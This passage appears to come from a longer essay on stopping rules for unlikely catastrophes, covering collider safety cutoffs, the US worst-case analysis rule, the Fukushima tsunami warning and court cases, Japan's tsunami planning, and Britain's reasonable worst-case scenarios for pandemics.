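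Several independent arguments help more than one very careful one. Giddings and Mangano gave three arguments for collider safety: black holes should evaporate, they should be unable to shed their charge if they don't evaporate, and the survival of white dwarfs is evidence of safety even if both predictions fail. If each argument had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed and the flaws were unrelated, all three would fail together one time in a billion. But the mistakes they might share matter more than the number of arguments, because a 1 in 100,000 chance of a mistake common to all three would make joint failure 10,000 times as likely.

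Under the break-even formula, remaining doubts that are much too small to justify stopping an experiment can still justify checking its safety again. At $7 million a life, 6.5 billion lives come to about $45 quadrillion, before counting future generations. If the LHC's discoveries were worth $10 billion, canceling it would have been worthwhile at a risk above about 1 in 4.5 million. A $1 million independent review during construction, with a one in ten chance of exposing any real danger in time, would have been worthwhile at a risk above about 1 in 4.5 billion. These figures support Kent's advice to agree on an acceptable risk and do the research well before an experiment is due to start.

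### Probability cutoffs

The simplest stopping rule is to ignore any catastrophe whose probability is below a fixed level. Engineers do something similar when they choose a design basis, and the British government does too when it leaves extremely unlikely versions of a risk out of its reasonable worst-case scenarios.

Kent discusses several cutoffs for an acceptable risk of destroying the world. The physicist Arthur Compton reportedly said he would have stopped the first atomic bomb test if the chance of global catastrophe had been above three in a million. The fear was that the bomb would set the atmosphere alight. Scientists at Los Alamos had found good reasons why it would not, but they had not calculated a probability, and the physicist Hans Bethe thought Compton had made up the figure "off the top of his head".

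Some people at Brookhaven and CERN discussed an "asteroid test", under which an artificial risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk of extinction by an asteroid. That natural risk is about one in a billion a year. Kent started instead from British rules on nuclear waste, which in effect forbid a risk above one in a million a year of killing about five people. Applying the same standard to six billion deaths gives a limit of 10^-15 a year. Counting the people who might live over the next billion years lowers the limit to 10^-22.

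| Cutoff, converted to ten years | Collapse of empty space (2 × 10^-36) | Strangelets, favored Moon bound (2 × 10^-11) | Strangelets, exploding stars (2 × 10^-8) | Strangelets, weakest Moon limit (10^-5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compton: 3 × 10^-6 in total | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Asteroid test: 10^-8 | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Nuclear waste rules: 10^-14 | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
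| With future generations: 10^-21 | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |

A "fail" means only that the evidence does not prove the risk to be below the cutoff.

The cutoffs are also hard to defend. Kent asks why a natural danger should excuse an avoidable one, and notes that an industry that killed 10,000 people a year could not defend itself by saying that everyone dies anyway. The main weakness is that a strict cutoff requires more certainty than a single argument can provide. If one argument in a thousand is flawed, showing that a risk is below 10^-14 requires confidence that it would be below 10^-11 even if the argument failed. Even the "pass" marks for the collapse of empty space depend on whether the cosmic-ray argument is sound.

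### Hansson's tests

The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposes tests that need no probabilities. One is whether the opposite effect is equally conceivable, and another is whether doing nothing could just as well lead to the same effect. If the answer to either is yes, the mere possibility of the effect gives no reason to choose one way or the other.

Ord and colleagues use this kind of reasoning to answer the objection that their formula would rule out dropping a pencil. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, but there is no known way it could, and not dropping it seems just as likely to do so.

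The collider is a harder case. Its discoveries might one day help save the world, but nobody can describe how, whereas physicists could describe in some detail how a strangelet would consume the Earth. The possibility of saving the world therefore doesn't cancel the possibility of destroying it. The test of asking what could happen if we do nothing brings in cosmic rays, which produce similar collisions whether or not anyone builds a collider. The comparison works well for the collapse of empty space but less well for strangelets and black holes, because those made by cosmic rays would move at different speeds from those made in a collider, so planners still have to work through the physics.

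Hansson also lists signs that a bare possibility deserves study:

- The uncertainty is greater on one side of the choice than on the other.
- The activity is new.
- Its possible effects have no clear limit in space or time.
- It disturbs a complex system in balance, such as the climate.

The collider clearly showed the sign of unlimited effects and partly showed the sign of novelty. Collisions at its energies already occur in nature, but their slow-moving products might be new. Together, these signs were enough to justify the safety reviews.

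The symmetry tests are weak because "equally conceivable" is a loose standard. Two outcomes can be equally easy to imagine even when one is a thousand times as likely as the other. Betz (2016), in *Accounting for Possibilities in Decision Making*, calls such arguments "weak and preliminary", to be replaced as people learn more. The signs are weak in a different way, because they help people decide when to start an inquiry but not when to end it.

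### Betz's three groups

Gregor Betz, a German philosopher, sorts possibilities by what people have shown about them. A possibility is "verified" if someone has shown that it is consistent with what is known, which doesn't mean that it will happen. It is "falsified" if someone has shown that existing knowledge rules it out. The remaining possibilities have been stated, but nobody has shown whether they are consistent with what is known.

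Under this scheme, the collapse of empty space at a collider is falsified, because cosmic rays would have caused it already. The destructive strangelet of 1999 was a merely stated possibility, because theory was too incomplete to show that it could exist and the evidence that excluded it relied on further assumptions. RHIC's results later moved it closer to being falsified. These distinctions are more informative than a single list of worst cases, and they keep planners from treating every story they cannot refute as a serious forecast. Maximin does not make them, so it would rule out the collider as long as a destructive strangelet stayed on the list.

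Black holes illustrate the main weakness of Betz's scheme. In 1999, reviewers had good reason to classify the possibility that a collider would create them as falsified, but new theories later reopened it. Betz accepts that such knowledge is fallible and wants planners to allow for surprises, but his scheme doesn't specify how much to spend on that. It also doesn't settle what to do about possibilities that have been neither established nor ruled out, which may be the largest group.

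In a debate about climate models, the philosopher Joel Katzav also objects, in *Arguing for and interpreting epistemic possibilities in climate science*, that Betz's notion of possibility is too demanding to use in practice, because checking a scenario against everything scientists know takes a great deal of work. Katzav would instead ask whether the scenario is consistent with knowledge of roughly how the system works, and would sometimes rank possibilities by how remote they are. Ranking seems sensible, but it brings back some of the judgment about likelihood that the scheme was supposed to avoid.

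### The American worst-case rule

American law had its own worst-case rule for several years. The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 requires federal agencies to prepare an environmental impact statement before any major action that would significantly affect the environment. According to *The Rise and Fall of Worst Case Analysis*, the Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that oversees the process, added a rule in 1978 for cases where important information was missing. If an agency could not obtain the information and still wanted to go ahead, it had to describe the worst case and indicate how probable it was. This is close to the modest reading of Clarke, since the rule did not forbid anything and required agencies to consider likelihood.

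The Fifth Circuit was the first appeals court to interpret the rule, in *Sierra Club v. Sigler* (1983). The case concerned a plan to bring supertankers of up to 320,000 tons into Galveston Bay, Texas, where the usual tankers averaged 50,000. About 98% of the state's commercial fishing depended on fish that spent part of their lives in the bay. The Army Corps of Engineers had modeled an average spill for only 24 hours, yet concluded that the effects of "any spill" on the bay as a whole would be minor. The Sierra Club wanted a study of what would happen if a supertanker lost its entire cargo, but a trial judge thought this would add nothing.

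The appeals court disagreed. It found this "precisely the type of situation" that the rule was for and overturned the Corps' decision to grant the permits (McChesney 1983, *CEQ's "Worst Case Analysis" Rule for EISs*). Six years later the Exxon Valdez showed what could happen when a company prepared for the spill "most likely to occur". The Galveston ruling is the best argument for the rule, because a tanker losing its cargo is a known kind of accident and the missing study was routine work.

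Other courts, especially the Ninth Circuit on the West Coast, applied the rule in ways that agencies found burdensome. The Council on Environmental Quality (1986) withdrew it. Agencies still had to consider unlikely catastrophes, but only if the analysis was supported by "credible scientific evidence", was not "pure conjecture" and was within reason. Masterman's *Worst Case Analysis* (1989) describes how the Ninth Circuit kept requiring worst-case analysis, reasoning that the Act itself demanded it. In *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), a case about a proposed ski resort in Washington State, the U.S. Supreme Court held that the Act did not require worst-case analysis and approved the new rule.

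The 1986 rule is a reasonable stopping rule for a collider. Physicists had published theories about strangelets and microscopic black holes, and an agency could have analyzed them using evidence from cosmic rays and earlier experiments. It could have dismissed a bare claim that something unknown might go wrong. The rule's weakness is that the agency that wants the project also decides, at least at first, what counts as credible. A new danger may also lack evidence because nobody has looked for any.

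No court applied the rule to the LHC. In March 2008 Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner sued in Hawaii to stop the collider, arguing that American agencies had helped build it without a proper environmental review. (Jaffe and colleagues had thanked Wagner for correspondence about short-lived strangelets.) The U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed the case, *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy* (2008), that September. The court found that the American role was too small to be a "major Federal action", because the United States had paid $531 million toward a cost of $5.84 billion and had no vote at CERN.

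Symmetry's *LHC lawsuit dismissed by US court* (2010) reproduces the appeal ruling, which went against Wagner on different grounds. The judges held that "speculative fear of future harm" gave him no right to sue, and that they could not control CERN in any case. Johnson (2009), in *The Black Hole Case*, notes that such obstacles had kept every LHC lawsuit from reaching a ruling on whether the machine was safe. He thinks courts need ways to examine such claims, including whether the experts have a stake in the answer. In the appeal, the demand for a "credible threat of harm" also worked as a stopping rule, but it put the burden on Wagner, who could hardly have met it without the kind of study he was asking for.

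In February 2025, after an order from President Trump, the Council published an interim rule removing all its environmental review regulations, including the 1986 rule. The removal took effect that April, and the Council made it final in January 2026. In May 2025 the Supreme Court told judges to defer to agencies' decisions about how far a review should go. The Act still requires agencies to consider "reasonably foreseeable" effects, but each agency now follows its own procedures, and there is no government-wide regulation on how to handle an unlikely catastrophe.

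## The Fukushima tsunami and Japan's planning since

On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9.0 earthquake off northeastern Japan sent a tsunami into the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. The reactors had already shut down automatically, but the water cut off the power to their cooling systems, and three melted down. In 2002, a government panel had warned that a large tsunami could start anywhere along the trench off that coast. In 2008 the plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), calculated how high such a wave might be. The warning was credible, but some seismologists disputed it, and Japanese courts have since had to rule on what TEPCO should have done about it.

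### The wave the plant was built for

The plant's design basis, the most severe event it had to withstand, included a tsunami of a set height. The table shows how this assumed height changed, in meters above the local reference sea level. Most figures come from the National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2014).

| Date | Basis | Height |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing, 1966 to 1972 | The tsunami from Chile's 1960 earthquake | 3.1 |
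| 2002 | A civil engineering society's method, based on past earthquakes | 5.7 |
| 2008 | TEPCO's trial calculation from the government's warning | Up to 15.7 |
| 2009 | The civil engineers' method with new seabed and tide data | 6.1 |
| March 2011 | Flood level at the plant | About 15.5 |

TEPCO raised seawater pumps after the 2002 and 2009 revisions, so it responded to new information when the change was small. But the main buildings of the four worst-hit units stood on ground only 10 meters high. All their backup generators and most of their batteries were at or below that level, behind doors that were not watertight. The Tokyo High Court's 2025 judgment, published by Courts in Japan, accepts that a wave just one meter above the ground could have cut off all power. When a slightly higher wave can do far more damage, planners need to know how far the design basis is from the height at which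 that happens. The engineers who studied the New Orleans levees had made a similar complaint.

The Onagawa plant was closer to the earthquake and met a wave of about 13 meters, but it stood on ground 14.8 meters high and suffered little damage. The margin was thin because the coast nearby sank by as much as 1.2 meters. Synolakis and Kânoğlu argue in *The Fukushima accident was preventable* that the planners' main error was to grossly underestimate the earthquake that the region should prepare for.

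### A credible but disputed warning

The warning came in July 2002 from the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion, a government body set up after the Kobe earthquake of 1995. Its experts counted three large "tsunami earthquakes" along the trench in 400 years, none off Fukushima, but judged that the next could happen anywhere along it. That rate gives an average of 0.225 in thirty years, so the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.225), or about 20%. They put the chance for any particular stretch about 200 kilometers long at about 6%.

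The Cabinet Office, which handles disaster policy, would have preferred not to publish the forecast. Its officials doubted that so little data could justify heavy spending, and they had a cautionary note added to the preface. In 2003 the Headquarters graded its confidence in both the location and the probability as C, on a scale from A to D. The panel had also made some of its choices partly for their effect on the public. When members disagreed about where an earthquake in 1611 had started, the chairman worried that counting fewer earthquakes would lower the probability and weaken the warning.

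Seismologists disagreed about where such earthquakes could happen. In 2004 the civil engineers' society asked six of them to divide their confidence between two views, that the earthquakes happen only where they have happened before and that they can happen anywhere along the trench. Two gave the second view 100%, two gave it 50% and two gave it 30%, for an average of 60%. In 2008 eight experts gave an average of 39% to the view that an earthquake off Fukushima could be as large as those further north.

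### The 15.7-meter calculation

TEPCO resisted the forecast from the start. In August 2002 the nuclear regulator asked it to calculate the tsunami that the forecast implied, and a TEPCO engineer argued against this for about forty minutes. The regulator eventually let the company treat the forecast as one branch of a long-term research project on probabilities.

In 2006 the government tightened its earthquake guidelines and told power companies to recheck their plants. TEPCO's engineers expected reviewers to insist on the 2002 forecast, so they commissioned a calculation of the tsunami it implied. On 10 June 2008 they told Sakae Muto, a senior nuclear executive, that the wave could reach 15.7 meters at the southern end of the site. The figure astonished everyone. Keeping the water out would take either a 10-meter wall on ground already 10 meters above sea level, or a lower wall and a breakwater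 at sea.

That summer Muto decided to ask the civil engineers' society to study the forecast before TEPCO committed to any construction. The study was due to finish in about 2012. TEPCO later told the National Research Council that there was no record of such an earthquake off Fukushima, and that neither the society nor government agencies assumed one there. The Council's committee found the lack of urgency "puzzling", because TEPCO was quick to act on new information about earthquake shaking.

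Studying a disputed possibility further can be sensible, but TEPCO did nothing in the meantime to protect the plant from the larger wave. In February 2009, a manager said at a meeting with the company's top executives that some people thought a tsunami of about 14 meters was possible, and nobody asked him why. TEPCO gave the regulator the 15.7-meter figure on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami.

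The owner of the Tokai plant, further down the coast, went along with TEPCO's plan for more study, though some of its staff objected to the delay. But it also built an embankment and fitted flood doors and shutters, finishing in September 2009. The High Court thought the doors inadequate as waterproofing, and they were never really tested because the 2011 wave did not flood Tokai's main area. Tokai still shows that a company could take some precautions while it studied a forecast.

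### What cheaper measures might have achieved

The National Research Council lists measures less disruptive than a giant wall: sealing the entrances to buildings, raising generators, batteries and switching equipment, and putting spare equipment higher up the site. Its committee was not certain that these would have prevented the accident, but thought they might have reduced the damage and given operators more time to restore power. The Carnegie Endowment (2012) is more confident that TEPCO could and should have upgraded the plant, noting that European operators had strengthened theirs after a 1999 flood at France's Blayais plant.

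Waterproofing and height also depend less on an exact forecast. In the 2008 calculation, water flooded the site from its northern and southern ends but rose only to 9.3 meters in front of the four lowest units, which stood on higher ground than that. In 2011 it came over the front as well. The earthquake released roughly sixteen times as much energy as the one in the forecast, so the 15.7-meter figure was right partly by luck. A generator on a hill would have been above the water regardless of its direction, but a wall built to fit the calculation might have been too low along the front.

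The break-even formula gives a rough idea of what such measures were worth. In 2022 a court put TEPCO's losses from the accident at 13.3 trillion yen. If 5 billion yen of waterproofing and spare equipment would have halved that loss and lasted ten years, the spending would have broken even at an accident probability of 0.075% over the ten years, or about 1 in 13,000 a year.

A 2004 hazard analysis for TEPCO put the chance of a 10-meter wave at just under 1 in 100,000 a year, too low to justify the work. But the 2002 forecast implies about a 2% chance of a tsunami earthquake off Fukushima in ten years. If the forecast had a 40% chance of being right, as the experts thought in 2008, and one in five such earthquakes would flood the site, the chance of flooding over the ten years was 0.16%, twice the break-even point. A second analysis for TEPCO, delivered just after the accident, put the chance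 of such a wave at nearly 1 in 10,000 a year, which would also have justified the work.

These figures justify cheap protection, even though they don't imply that the accident was likely. A planner didn't have to settle the scientific dispute, because a 40% chance that the warning was right was enough to act on.

Some of TEPCO's other precautions helped in a disaster they were not designed for. After an earthquake damaged another of its plants in 2007, the company installed a fire-fighting system at Fukushima that could pump water into the reactors, and built an earthquake-resistant emergency center. Operators relied on both in 2011.

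### How the courts treated the warning

Nobody disputed in court that TEPCO had the 15.7-meter figure. The judges disagreed about how strong a warning has to be before executives must act, and about which action those executives should have considered.

| Court and case | Action considered | View of the 2002 forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo District Court, 2022, shareholders against executives | Prompt protection against a tsunami | Credible enough to require action | Four executives owe TEPCO 13.3 trillion yen |
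| Tokyo High Court, 2025, appeal in the same case | Closing the plant until the work was finished | Deserved respect, but not strong enough | Award overturned |
| Supreme Court, 2025, criminal case | Closing the plant | Did not show a "realistic possibility" | Two executives acquitted |

The district court found the government's assessment "scientifically credible", according to JURIST's *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling* (2025). The court held that the executives should have ordered protective work quickly and that this work would very probably have prevented the accident. The shareholders argued that waterproofing would have taken about two years.

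The High Court reasoned that if a wave was likely enough to require urgent work, it could also come during the work, so the plant would have to close until the work was done. Closing it would have meant closing its sister plant too, and the two produced about 23% of the electricity used in TEPCO's region. The executives therefore needed grounds strong enough to convince people who cared mainly about the power supply. The court found that a forecast graded C, on which experts disagreed, was not enough. The judges also rejected waterproofing on its own, because the usual practice was to keep water off the site and nobody at the time would have relied on doors to hold back several meters of water.

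The court was surely right that the warning could not justify closing the plants. They produced about 66 billion kilowatt-hours a year, and replacing nuclear fuel with fossil fuel cost at least 6.3 yen more per kilowatt-hour, or over 400 billion yen a year. Even if closure prevented the whole 13.3 trillion yen loss, it would break even only if the chance of that loss was about 3% a year. But the court's reasoning makes the case for a cheap precaution depend on the case for closure, when a danger too small to justify closing a plant can still justify moving its generators.

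The criminal charges concerned 44 deaths, mostly of people who died after a long and difficult evacuation. The prosecuting lawyers had not shown that walls or other works would have been ready in time, so the Supreme Court of Japan (2025) considered only whether the executives should have closed the plant. It found that the evidence did not prove beyond reasonable doubt that they could foresee enough to require closure. This is narrower than Newsday's report that the court found a tsunami of that size unforeseeable.

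Justice Koichi Kusano agreed with the acquittal but wrote separately that TEPCO had a duty to report the 15.7-meter result promptly and had failed to do so for more than two years and ten months. If TEPCO had reported it, the government might have ordered protective work. The reactors had to stop for inspection at least every thirteen months and, under such an order, could not have restarted until the work was done, so all of them might have been idle when the tsunami came. Kusano admitted that the government might not have given the order. Still, reporting the result would have cost TEPCO almost nothing, and it would have let the government, which did not have to pay for the wall, make the decision.

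Suits against the government have mostly depended on whether a state order to TEPCO would have prevented the accident. In January 2024, according to Japan's Ministry of Justice, the Tokyo High Court held that the state was not liable, whether or not the tsunami was foreseeable, because it had not been shown that such an order would have worked. The Supreme Court had ruled for the state in 2022, and lower courts have followed it. In September 2026 the Osaka District Court ordered TEPCO to pay some evacuees about 90 million yen but rejected their claim against the state (张, 2026, *日本一法院判决东电赔偿福岛核事故避难者*).

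The High Court judges who cleared the executives in 2025 added that directors of nuclear companies should face a stricter standard in future. They reasoned that earthquake records will always be short, so directors cannot wait for precise forecasts. This moves the law toward Clarke's position, though the judges did not say how weak a warning could be and still require action.

### Walls for some waves, evacuation for others

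Disaster planners changed course much faster than the courts. In 2006 a panel of the Central Disaster Management Council, which the prime minister chairs, had left an earthquake off Fukushima out of its plans. In September 2011 another of the council's panels called for planning around the largest earthquakes and tsunamis that scientists could conceive of, even where history held no example. It divided tsunamis into two levels:

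- **Level 1** tsunamis come roughly once every few decades to 150 years. Seawalls should hold them back and protect homes and businesses as well as lives.
- **Level 2** tsunamis are the largest conceivable and come perhaps once in several hundred or a thousand years. They may pass over the walls, so the aim is to save lives, mainly through evacuation, supported by warnings, high ground and careful land use.

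Japan's system is one of the best answers to the objection that worst-case planning has no place to stop. Planners base the height of seawalls on how often tsunamis of a given size occur, and they plan evacuation for the largest conceivable tsunami. New Orleans rebuilt its levees to a 1-in-100-year standard, but Japan also plans for water coming over the top. The system's weakness is that the "largest conceivable" tsunami depends on what the scientists making the estimate can conceive of. The system also suits towns better than nuclear plants, because a reactor cannot be evacuated.

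### The Nankai Trough

Planners soon applied the idea to the Nankai Trough, an undersea trench off southwestern Japan where great earthquakes have struck roughly every 100 to 200 years. In 2012 the Cabinet Office, which had wanted to hold back the Fukushima forecast ten years earlier, published a scenario for a magnitude 9.1 earthquake there. It updated the estimates in March 2025.

| Worst case | 2012 estimate | 2025 estimate |
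|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 323,000 | 298,000 |
| Of these, from the tsunami | 230,000 | 215,000 |
| Economic loss | 220 trillion yen | 292 trillion yen |

The government had aimed in 2014 to cut the potential death toll by 80% within ten years, but the new estimate was only 8% lower, partly because better terrain data enlarged the area expected to flood. The toll also depends heavily on how many people evacuate immediately. The highest figure assumes that only 20% do, and if 70% did, estimated tsunami deaths would fall below 100,000.

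These are deaths in one very bad scenario, not a prediction. Government seismologists think an earthquake of the largest size is at least ten times rarer than the ordinary great earthquakes of the Nankai Trough. If it comes once in 1,000 years, the expected toll is about 300 deaths a year. An evacuation tower that stands for fifty years has about a 5% chance of being needed in such a tsunami. If it would save 100 people then, it saves about five lives on average, and more if it also helps in smaller tsunamis. That can easily justify building a tower, but it would hardly justify a 34-meter wall.

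### Kuroshio

The highest wave in the 2012 scenario, about 34 meters, was at Kuroshio, a small fishing and farming town in Kochi Prefecture. At first some residents despaired, as critics of worst-case thinking would expect. Older residents said there was no point in running. One woman with weak legs wrote a short poem in which her son promises to die with her if the great tsunami comes.

The town government treated giving up as the main problem. It adopted a goal of no deaths and assigned about 200 employees, whatever their usual jobs, to work with particular neighborhoods. Residents recorded how each of nearly 3,800 households would escape and who would need help. The town built paths up the hills and evacuation towers, one of them over 20 meters high, and held repeated drills. It also started a cannery for emergency food and named the brand after the 34 meters. The woman with weak legs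 later wrote another poem, about going to an evacuation drill.

Kuroshio shows that an extreme scenario need not paralyze people. It is weaker evidence that the scenario made them prepare, because the town also had determined local leaders, outside researchers and, from 2013, larger national subsidies for escape routes and towers. A town told to expect a 34-meter tsunami but given no help preparing might have reacted very differently. No great tsunami has yet tested the drills. Residents who give up on a town can also leave it, and Kuroshio's population fell from about 12,400 in 2010 to 10,300 in 2020, although rural Kochi was shrinking anyway.

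Very large numbers can also make smaller dangers look harmless. Satoko Oki and Kazuya Nakayachi compared surveys from before and after the 2011 disaster and found that the share of people who regarded a wave of three meters or less as dangerous had fallen from about 70% to under half. A wave of that size can easily kill. They attribute the change to anchoring, in which a striking number shifts people's later judgments toward it. A town that publicizes a 34-meter wave therefore also has to teach residents to evacuate for a two-meter one.

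### How likely is it?

For years the government said a great Nankai earthquake had a 70 to 80% chance of happening within thirty years. Many people associated this figure with the 34-meter wave, but it covered all earthquakes of magnitude 8 to 9, and the largest of these are far rarer than the rest. Combining the worst consequence with the probability of a milder event greatly exaggerates the danger.

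Seismologists have also criticized the probability itself. It came from a model in which a larger earthquake releases more strain, so the next takes longer to arrive. The evidence was how far the ground rose at Murotsu, a harbor in Kochi. It rose about 1.8 meters in 1707, and the next earthquake came 147 years later. It rose 1.2 meters in 1854, and the next came 92 years later. Those intervals work out to about 1.2 to 1.3 centimeters of uplift per year of waiting. The ground rose 1.15 meters in 1946, so at the 1854 rate the next earthquake would come 88 years later, around 2034.

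The geophysicist Manabu Hashimoto and his colleagues pointed out that the older measurements were very uncertain and that the result depends on a single harbor. The government did not use this method for Japan's other offshore earthquakes, and a more standard method gave a chance of about 20%. The Tokyo Shimbun newspaper reported that seismologists had wanted to give the lower figure more prominence in 2013, but disaster officials objected that this would weaken support for preparation. In 2003 the Headquarters had rated the reliability of its Nankai forecast A, compared with C for the forecast that covered Fukushima. In September 2025 it published two ranges: 60% to more than 90% with the old model, revised to allow for the errors, and 20 to 50% with the other.

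Even 20% would justify towers and drills along the Nankai coast, so the dispute matters more for other regions. Robert Geller, a seismologist at the University of Tokyo, observed in 2011 that every Japanese earthquake since 1979 that had killed ten or more people had struck where the government's hazard maps showed a relatively low risk. The maps also showed a low probability for the Noto Peninsula, where an earthquake killed hundreds of people in 2024. A high probability for Nankai can help Kuroshio get its towers, but it may also persuade people elsewhere that the next disaster won't happen where they live.

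## Britain's reasonable worst-case scenarios

Japan now plans for two sizes of tsunami on each coast, but Britain usually plans for only one version of each risk, the reasonable worst-case scenario. *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (UK government, 2026) defines this as the worst plausible version of a risk, excluding highly unlikely extremes. The National Risk Register is the public edition of the classified National Security Risk Assessment. The latest Register, published on 14 July 2026, covers 87 separate risks, from heatwaves to attacks on satellites, and eight linked scenarios.

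During the 2009 swine flu pandemic, many people mistook the reasonable worst case for a forecast. Covid-19, which arrived in 2020, matched neither of the two worst cases officials had chosen.

### How officials write a scenario

Each risk is assigned to a government department, which writes the scenario and estimates its likelihood and harm. The Cabinet Office, which coordinates the departments, challenges their drafts, and expert panels review them. Guidance from 2019, released as evidence by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), explains the method in detail.

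Officials apply the word "reasonable" in two ways, the first of which is as a cutoff. In 2019 an accident or natural hazard generally needed at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening in the next year to be included. (The guidance also gives this cutoff as 0.00001%, which is a hundred times too low.) For an attack, officials wanted credible evidence that somebody had the intent and the means, and that Britain was vulnerable. The cutoff's usefulness depends on the quality of the estimates compared with it. TEPCO's 2004 estimate of the chance of a 10-meter wave at Fukushima would have narrowly failed this test, while its later estimate would have passed.

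The second is judgment. Above the cutoff, officials use past events, data and intelligence to choose a version that is "challenging yet plausible". The guidance gives no number for plausibility.

The guidance also let officials leave out a risk if its effects resembled those of a more likely one. This kept the list short, but it had serious consequences for pandemic planning.

Officials then score each scenario for likelihood and harm. They estimate the chance of accidents and natural hazards over five years, and of attacks over two, because attackers' plans and abilities change faster. They place each estimate in one of five bands: below 0.2%, 0.2 to 1%, 1 to 5%, 5 to 25%, and above 25%. They score harm from 1 to 5 across seven categories, including human welfare, the economy and essential services. A pandemic currently gets 5 for harm and falls in the 5 to 25% band. Officials assess slow-building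 risks, such as climate change and AI, separately.

The scores guide planning. Under the 2019 guidance, risks that scored high on both scales were likely to need their own plans. For risks with limited or moderate effects, officials took the all-hazards approach. They decided case by case how to plan for severe but less likely risks. The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 separately requires councils, emergency services and health bodies to assess local risks and keep emergency plans. In England they work through 38 local resilience forums, which publish their own risk registers.

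A single standard makes risks easier to compare. If one department described a mild flood and another a severe cyberattack, the scores would mostly reflect how pessimistic each department was. But any risk has many versions, from common and mild to rare and severe, and the Register gives the likelihood and harm of only one.

It is easy to mistake the probability of a hazard for the probability of its reasonable worst case. When Matt Hancock became health secretary in 2018, he received a briefing note that gave a flu pandemic a 3% chance each year and a reasonable worst case of 750,000 deaths. The 3% came from counting the twentieth century's three flu pandemics, but only the 1918 pandemic was anywhere near that severe. If one pandemic in three is that bad, the yearly chance of the worst case is 1%. Its five-year chance is then just under 5% instead of about 14%, which puts it in a lower likelihood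 band. People made the same mistake in public discussion of the Nankai Trough.

### Swine flu and the 65,000 deaths

In April 2009 a new influenza virus, soon known as swine flu, spread from Mexico and the United States to Britain. British officials later released planning assumptions with a reasonable worst case of 65,000 deaths. England's chief medical officer told reporters that this was a figure to plan against, not a prediction. Some reported it that way, but the impression spread that the government was predicting that many deaths. By 18 March 2010 the known death toll was 457, less than 1% of the planning figure.

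The four British health ministers asked Deirdre Hine, a former chief medical officer for Wales, to review the response to the 2009 flu pandemic. In *The 2009 Influenza Pandemic*, Hine (2010) judged the response "proportionate and effective" and thought the earlier preparations had been good value. According to Williams (2010), the response cost £1.2 billion, of which about £655 million went on preparing for a flu pandemic.

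The break-even formula supports her view of the preparations. Suppose they would prevent only 1% of the deaths in a pandemic that killed 750,000 people, and each life is valued at £1 million. They would save lives worth £7.5 billion, and would break even if the pandemic had about a 9% chance of happening. A pandemic that comes once a century has nearly a 10% chance of arriving within ten years, so the preparations would pay for themselves if they lasted that long. So the mildness of swine flu doesn't show that the money was wasted.

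Hine was more critical of the planning figure. Some of her interviewees objected that planners had picked the most pessimistic value for every unknown, which made the combination extremely unlikely. Suppose planners have three unknowns, such as how many people fall ill, how many of those need a hospital and how many die. For each they choose a value that is reasonable on its own, with a one in ten chance of being exceeded. If the three are unrelated, the chance that all of them exceed the chosen values is 1 in 1,000.

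She also found general agreement that the phrase "reasonable worst case" was unhelpful, because it suggests something fairly likely. She asked ministers to reconsider it, but sixteen years later the government still uses it. She also suggested publishing scientific forecasts regularly, which may have been a better idea than changing the name. She thought regularly changing figures would make any one of them less newsworthy and show how uncertain they all were.

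Hine noticed that governments without much information tend to assume the worst and spend accordingly. The alternative is to act on the most likely outcome, watch events closely and change course if necessary. She wanted ministers to choose deliberately between the two approaches. The vaccine contracts show that they can sometimes do a little of both. Britain had arranged to buy between 30 million and 132 million doses. The larger number was enough to give everyone two doses, but one turned out to be sufficient. One supplier, Baxter, had agreed to a break clause, but another, GSK, had refused. A break clause is worth some extra money because it lets the government prepare for the worst without paying for all the doses if they aren't needed.

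A worst case also doesn't settle how much the government should prepare for. Hine pointed out that ministers still had to decide whether to pay for the capacity to cope with all 750,000 deaths in the national plan, but she did not recommend a figure.

### The disease between two scenarios

The Department of Health's *UK Influenza Pandemic Preparedness Strategy 2011* drew on the experience of swine flu and was still Britain's only pandemic strategy when Covid-19 arrived. It assumed that half the population would have symptoms and that 2.5% of those would die without effective treatment. In a population of 67 million, that would be about 837,500 deaths.

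The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report*, published in July 2024, compares the flu scenario with the only other scenario officials had for a new human disease.

| Risk assessment | Pandemic influenza | Other emerging infectious disease |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 deaths, half the population ill | 200 deaths, 2,000 people ill |
| 2016 | 750,000 deaths, half the population ill | 101 to 1,000 deaths, 2,000 to 10,000 people ill |
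| 2019 | 820,000 deaths, half the population ill | 200 deaths, 2,000 people ill |

Covid-19 killed more than 200,000 people in Britain, about a quarter of the deaths in the 2019 flu scenario and a thousand times the number in the other scenario. Britain needed a scenario in which a new disease other than influenza could spread as widely as influenza. A larger worst case would not have helped, because the flu scenario already had more deaths than Covid-19.

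The rule for shortening the list helps explain why there was no such scenario. It discouraged including several scenarios with similar consequences, and officials assumed that pandemic flu was representative of all pandemics. For other diseases, the health department relied on the 2002–03 outbreak of SARS, a coronavirus that spread to many countries but was contained. Its expert advisers had called another outbreak of that size "likely", but warned that they could not estimate the likelihood or impact of anything larger. The department put the SARS-sized outbreak in the risk assessment, and the warning had little effect.

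The two scenarios also made opposite assumptions about the response. The 2019 flu scenario left out any measures to slow the disease, because their effects were hard to predict. The other scenario assumed that basic contact tracing (finding and warning the people a patient has met) would control the outbreak. Much of the gap between 820,000 deaths and 200 may therefore come from these assumptions. This undermines the main argument for a single standard, that it makes risks comparable.

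From 2008 to 2019, the national risk assessments repeatedly stated that the health department had a contingency plan for SARS. When the Inquiry asked for the plan, it received only an interim plan from 2003 and an internal plan for a related disease, each belonging to a single health agency. The Inquiry was not satisfied that a national plan had ever existed.

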